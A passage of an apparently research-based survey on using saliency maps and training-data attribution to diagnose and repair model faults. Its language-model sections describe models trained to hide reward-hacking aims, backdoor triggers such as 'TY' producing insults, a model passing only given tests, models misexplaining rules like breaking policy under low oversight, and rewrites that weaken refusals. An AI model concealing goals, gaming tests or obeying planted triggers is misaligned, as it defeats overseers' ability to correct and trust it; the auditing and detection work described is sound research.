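|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| | Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| | Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Shapes in 3D scenes | Square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| | Stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| | Noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

The classifier often succeeded even when the image had no signal. When given TracIn's examples for images from the affected class that lacked the signal, it was right 82 to 94 per cent of the time, which supports the exception above. More surprisingly, in the 3D scenes it almost always identified flawed models from maps of images that had no signal and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have alerted a person.

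This shows that the explanations contained evidence of the fault, but a developer couldn't easily use it. The classifier was trained on 140 models, half of which had exactly the fault it was meant to detect. A developer who has one suspicious model and doesn't know what is wrong with it couldn't train such a classifier. It would be more useful to train the classifier on some kinds of fault and test it on others.

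### Planted patches and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are faults that a particular trigger sets off. For example, pasting a smiley face onto a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time. For each trigger patch, they had altered one in every 3,000 training images, so a developer browsing the training data could easily miss the changes.

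They tested 16 saliency methods on two networks, using 100 photographs that already contained a trigger patch. A good map should highlight the patch, so they computed the correlation between each map and the patch's location, and did the same for an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods beat the edge detector modestly on average.

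This benchmark can underrate a map that highlights only the smiley's eyes, which gets a low score but might still alert a person. But it also makes the task easier by giving every method an image with the trigger. Occlusion's success may not carry over to other faults. Casper and colleagues note that it works less well for very small features, very large ones and faults that depend on several features together.

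They also tested nine methods that use the network itself to construct a suspicious image, so the developer doesn't need an example of the trigger. One thousand people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options; 100 saw the output of each method, and another 100 saw the output of all nine. With the best single methods, people chose correctly a little less than half the time, compared with one in eight by guessing. No method worked well for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. These methods may help when a developer doesn't know which prediction to explain, but they can't replace an explanation of a particular prediction.

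### Hidden behaviour in language models

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a language model and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

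So people can sometimes uncover a fault that a model conceals. But four teams and one model are too few to show how much any tool, or access to the training data, helped. A team with more access may do better because its members are more skilled or used other tools. The same teams can't repeat the test with different access, because they already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start each attempt without knowing the answer. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to reveal them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was right.

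| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many texts | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of many answers for the model | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

They tested no saliency or training data attribution methods, but one of their cases shows why training data could help. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write user messages, many of them came from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. The agent found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 attempts for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another, while an agent using ordinary chat rarely found it.

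Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the fault. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent did not form the right hypothesis from this clue. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, much like the people who noticed odd saliency maps but recommended the model anyway.

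In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested saliency on language models more directly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input had ten named fields, and the rule used one to four of them. For instance, a model might break a safety policy only if logging is off, oversight is low and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation that named other fields, and some learned no explanation.

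In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, an AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, inferred a rule and predicted the model's other decisions. When the model explained itself correctly, its explanations helped the agent at least as much as any tool that examined the model's internals. When the model gave a false explanation or none, gradient-based scores for the input fields raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. The researchers suggest that the gradients tracked which fields drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields were present and their values.

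This result is some of the better evidence that saliency can help find what a model learned, although the gain is small and the investigator was not a person. The task also suits saliency unusually well, because every input contains every field, including the relevant one, and there are only ten candidates. A hidden trigger that is absent from the inputs would pose the same problem as the missing hospital tag.

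A comparable test of training-level explanations needs a fault whose source in the training data is known. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) created one by using reinforcement learning to train a small language model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT", and recorded which of the model's own training answers were boosted to plant this behaviour. In three earlier training runs with a similar set-up, removing the boosted answers and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference. With only 20 test prompts, a drop of 15 points is three responses, but the contrast appeared in all three runs. A trial could give people a model like this one and its training data, and compare how often they find the responsible answers with and without attribution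 scores.

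## Using explanations to correct a model

A developer who has found a fault in a model can repair it in two ways. One is to mark the parts of the inputs that shouldn't matter and retrain the model with a penalty for responding to them. The other is to find the training examples that caused the fault and relabel, remove, reweight or rewrite them.

Suppose a developer working with the ridge regression datasets decides that the second feature is spurious. Adding a penalty of 35w₂² to the quantity that training minimises lowers w₂ from 0.8 to 0.1 and the prediction at (0, 3) from 2.4 to 0.3. The result is the same for datasets A and B, whereas deleting one second-axis record has a much larger effect in A. With the penalty, the developer therefore doesn't need to find the responsible records. But the penalty also imposes the developer's belief on the model, even if that belief is wrong. Here it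 would make the model's predictions much worse, because the second feature is part of the true rule.

### Penalising reliance on marked features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train classifiers to minimise

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss, where pₙₖ is the probability that the model gives class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Aₙⱼ is 1 if somebody has marked feature j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise, so the second term is large if the log-probabilities change quickly with a marked feature. The last term keeps the parameters small. The method doesn't require the log-probabilities to change quickly with relevant features, because they can rightly change slowly when an example is far from the decision boundary.

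When there are only two classes, training can reduce the penalty by making the model less confident, even if it still uses the marked feature. In a logistic regression with weight w on that feature, the slope inside the brackets is w(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of one class. Its size is 0.9w when p is 0.95 but 0 when p is 0.5.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a small network got 55 per cent of the test images right, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on digits without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the normal level. In another test, they joined measurements of flowers to measurements from breast cancer patients, so that a network could use either to predict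 the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered the network's accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent without the penalty, but made almost no difference with it.

These are good results, but the researchers had planted both faults, so they knew exactly what to mark without first having to notice the grey squares on a saliency map. Marking examples also takes work. On a toy dataset of coloured images, switching the network from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5 per cent of the data, although 50 were enough when every training batch included marked examples.

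A developer must also choose λ₁ without relying on accuracy on held-out data, the usual guide, because those data often contain the same spurious signal. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms about equal in size.

Developers who don't know what to mark can train a series of models, each penalized for relying on the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then pick the model with the most sensible reasons for its predictions. On the digits with squares, one step of this process restored normal accuracy, but by the last step some predictions had begun to depend on the squares again.

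### Better maps without better predictions

The new saliency maps may not show whether a repair worked. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models with better maps also make better predictions.

In one task, networks had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In the training data, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test data 90 per cent came from the other. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading feature was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which was misleading in the same way. The marked regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

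The researchers compared ordinary training with five corrections:

- Masking shuffles the pixels outside the marked region of each training image.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's activations for the full image and for the shuffled one.
- Adversarial training uses a second network that tries to tell these activations apart, and trains the first network to prevent it.
- GradMask penalises slopes outside the region, using the difference between the two classes' scores.
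- The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the log-probabilities.

They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. They measured each map's overlap with the marked region as the area both cover divided by the area either covers. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and its overlap figures are for gradient maps on the misleading data.

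| Training | Heart: AUC, misleading data | Map overlap | AUC, balanced data | Pneumonia: AUC, misleading data | Map overlap | AUC, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masking | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
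| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Masking, which uses no explanation, gave the best predictions for enlarged hearts, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the marked region than those from ordinary training. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but reduced the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap for pneumonia, but its predictions were no better than guessing, so overlap was a poor basis for choosing a pneumonia network.

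The corrections could also do harm. On balanced data, where there was nothing to correct, masking reduced the pneumonia network to guessing and ActDiff lowered the AUC for hearts from 0.93 to 0.63. GradMask was the safest choice, since it helped somewhat on the misleading data and did almost no damage on the balanced data. Ross's penalty didn't help in either task. Its gap at p = 0.5 may be part of the reason, since GradMask doesn't have this gap.

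Viviano and colleagues suggest why a network can keep responding to areas outside the marked region. Pattern detectors learned inside the region can also react to similar patterns elsewhere, and the region itself may contain misleading signals. The marks may also be part of the problem, since a circle around most of the chest only crudely describes what a doctor looks at. The datasets were small, and the differences between training and test data were extreme. On a simpler dataset of crosses with a planted marker, however, better overlap was associated with better predictions.

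So a cleaner map is weak evidence that a repair worked. Testing the new model on images where the suspected signal is absent or reversed gives much better evidence, and such tests revealed the failures in this study.

### Choosing which labels to check

The simplest way to repair training data is to correct wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of 4,147 emails and trained a spam filter on the full set. They then simulated a person who checks some of the emails and corrects every flipped label, starting with the emails that have the most influence on their own loss. This self-influence estimates how much worse the model would fit an email if training had left it out. They compared this order with two baselines: checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and checking in random order. Over 40 repetitions, checking by influence repaired the data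 with fewer checks than either baseline.

Self-influence differs from the loss in a useful way. For a linear model with a squared loss, it equals

2 × loss × leverage

where leverage is again the example's share of the curvature. The single second-axis record in dataset A has a self-influence of 2 × 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.256, and each of the four in B has 2 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.016. If the model fits two emails equally badly, this puts the one with more effect on the model first. The simulated person never made a mistake, though, and didn't have to understand an explanation, so the experiment tests the order of checking and not whether influence scores help people.

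Finding the influential records doesn't always show how to repair the data. Koh and Liang also studied a model that predicts which diabetic patients will return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the training data, three had returned, and the researchers removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't. A model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test data. For one such mistake, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Their records were correct, so relabelling them would introduce errors, and deleting them would leave the model with no data on children. The right repair is to restore the 20 records that were removed.

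Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, give the person who checks the labels a reason for each check. Their method, CINCER, is for data that arrive one example at a time. When a new example arrives, CINCER computes

margin = probability of the model's answer − probability of the given label

If the model gives a picture labelled "1" a probability of 0.1 of being a 1 and 0.8 of being a 7, the margin between the two is 0.7. If the margin is above some threshold, CINCER treats the label as suspicious and looks for a counter-example, the training example that most supports the suspicion. It considers only examples labelled "7", so that the annotator can see the connection, and picks the one whose removal would most raise the probability of "1", according to an influence estimate. The annotator then checks both pictures and can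 relabel either one.

The counter-example matters because the model may have flagged the new label for a bad reason. If the counter-example is a 1 that somebody mislabelled "7", the new label may be right. Earlier systems checked only new labels, so a mistake that got into the training data stayed there and could keep the model from flagging similar mistakes later.

Teso and colleagues found that ordinary influence functions gave unstable rankings for their networks, so they used another measure of curvature, computed for the last layer only. They report that also cleaning the counter-examples substantially improved the data and models. This supports CINCER as a way to choose which labels to check. It is weaker evidence that seeing the pair helps people, since an annotator who knew the right labels would improve the data just as much.

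### Finding bad examples in a language model's training data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, trace a language model's bad answers to training examples with a method called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It takes two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. One is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which reflect what the user asked. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activations would have to change to start that answer. RepT joins the two lists into a signature h and scores a training example by

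cos(h(training example), h(bad answer))

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that contained planted examples. In one task, 250 of 5,000 examples complied with harmful requests. In another, 250 of 5,000 began with the trigger "TY" and had an insult in the answer. In the last two, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a false fact, giving either "Na" instead of "Ag" as the symbol for silver or "Korea" instead of "Canada". After training, the models showed the planted behaviour in 78 to 100 per cent of tests.

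RepT was compared with six methods based on parameter gradients, including influence functions and TracIn. For each method, the table gives the percentage of its 100 top-ranked examples that were planted, as a range over the three models.

| Planted examples | Random choice | Influence functions | Best of the six baselines | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5 | 5.6–22.5 | 42.5–55.6 | 98.4–100 |
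| Trigger and insult | 5 | 3.1–5.4 | 5.1–9.8 | 99.9–100 |
| Silver as "Na" | 10 | 34.7–43.4 | 39.1–52.7 | 93.9–98.0 |
| Canada as "Korea" | 10 | 27.6–38.9 | 33.8–45.3 | 88.2–92.0 |

RepT did far better than the other methods in every task, and on the triggered insults the others did little better than chance. RepT took about 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. On a 70-billion-parameter model, its precision on harmful answers was still 98.5 per cent.

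However, none of the six baselines was a simple text search. A developer who had seen the insults could probably have found their source by searching for "TY" or the insults themselves. RepT's score is also closer to measuring similarity than to estimating the effect of deleting an example, so a high rank doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently without it.

Li and colleagues leave repairing the model to future work. Their results suggest that removing the planted data would help, because models fine-tuned only on clean data almost never showed the bad behaviour, though one complied with 11 per cent of harmful requests. But a developer wouldn't know how many examples to remove. Even someone who knew to delete the top 250 would leave between two and nine harmful ones, and only retraining could show whether those were enough to keep the behaviour.

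### Removing the examples

The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. This made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then tried several ways of removing 6,000 examples and trained again.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
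|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model's judgment | 97% | 0% |

A language model that just read each example did best, and EK-FAC, which took the most computing time, barely beat random removal. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than comparing activations did but left twice as many misaligned answers, so the amount of bad data removed doesn't fully predict how well a repair works.

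Filtering mostly failed to change the ordinary habits that the same researchers studied, but it worked for refusal of harmful requests. Removing the examples that a probe or a language model selected made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems made it refuse more. Together, these results are good evidence that the examples taught the model to refuse. The successful filtering by Goodfire and by Kowal and colleagues also concerned harmful behaviour, which may be easier to trace to particular data than a general style of answering.

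### Rewriting the examples

Removing a training example changes little if other examples contain the same information, as in dataset B. But changing the label of one of dataset B's four second-axis records from 1 to −1 lowers the prediction at (0, 3) from 2.4 to 1.2, eight times as much as deleting that record would.

Koh and Liang used changes of this kind to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. For each of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right, they altered one of its 1,800 training images too slightly for a person to see and retrained the last layer. This reversed the answer for 57 per cent of the test images. Altering ten training images for each test image reversed the answer for all but one.

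Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these changes as ways to repair language models. They wanted the models to abstain more often, that is, to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstaining answers to 300 such questions. They took 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking, which they call supposedly helpful and supposedly harmful. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced each answer with one of 80 stock phrases for abstaining. To weaken abstention, they instead used 20 stock phrases for complying. An algorithm made every change, and another language model judged the results.

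Deleting or doubling the chosen examples had weak and inconsistent effects on all four models. These changes often did no better than the same changes to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Changing the weight further or choosing more examples produced no regular pattern. Rewriting the examples both raised and lowered abstention as intended, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten.

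The table shows the results of rewriting answers as abstentions. In each cell, the first number is recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The second is precision, the percentage of its abstentions that were right.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 35.4 / 66.3 | 38.5 / 66.3 | 43.0 / 63.1 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
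| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5 / 74.6 | 47.6 / 67.2 | 56.1 / 69.4 | 63.2 / 63.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0 / 72.5 | 47.5 / 72.3 | 62.8 / 66.0 | 49.3 / 71.7 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9 / 77.0 | 50.2 / 72.7 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 63.3 / 67.7 |

Rewriting the selected examples raised recall by 2 to 16 percentage points more than rewriting random ones, so the choice of examples mattered. This gain doesn't show that the influence estimates are accurate, because they predict the effect of changing an example's weight, not of rewriting it. Experiments that changed the weights mostly failed to confirm the estimates. Luo and colleagues therefore use them only to decide where to intervene.

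The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples often caused a large early rise in abstention that later faded. Rewriting the supposedly harmful ones caused a slower rise that was sometimes still growing late in training. Gemma was an exception, since rewriting the helpful examples worked better for it in the end. Testing only one checkpoint could therefore lead to choosing the wrong set.

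Simpler ways of choosing examples did less well overall. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect unanswerable questions and rewrote the examples it scored highest. This worked about as well as influence for weakening abstention, but much less well for strengthening it, probably because many of those examples already contained abstentions. On the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen by TRAK and several simpler scores also had less lasting effects. Rankings from that model usually beat random choice on the other three models as well, so a developer might not need to compute influence on a large model.

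The main side effect was unnecessary abstention. The largest model's recall and precision imply that, for every 100 unanswerable questions, correct abstentions rose from about 47 to 63 and wrong ones from about 14 to 30. Each model's share of correctly handled questions stayed within 1.5 points of its original value, so the models became more cautious but hardly better at telling which questions they should answer. The extra abstentions were mostly on the two kinds of question that Luo and colleagues had targeted. On the smallest model, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 38.7 to about 36 per cent, but rewriting random examples lowered it as much.

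They repeated the experiment with harmful requests on the largest model, using stock refusals in place of abstentions. In the table, higher scores are better on both tests.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | Avoiding exaggerated caution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Helpful examples rewritten as refusals | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.80 | 0.50 |
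| Helpful examples rewritten to comply | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Random examples rewritten to comply | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Helpful examples deleted | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Random examples deleted | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Choosing the examples by influence made rewriting them as refusals more effective, but it also greatly lowered the score on the second test. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the score fell just as far when the new answers encouraged compliance. When the aim was to weaken refusals, choosing by influence made almost no difference on the first test, though it did on some others.

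Rewriting training data can fail too. In the filtering experiments, researchers removed bold markup from all their training data, but the model used bold in just as many answers. They suspect that it had already learned this habit in an earlier stage of training, which changes to the fine-tuning data couldn't affect.
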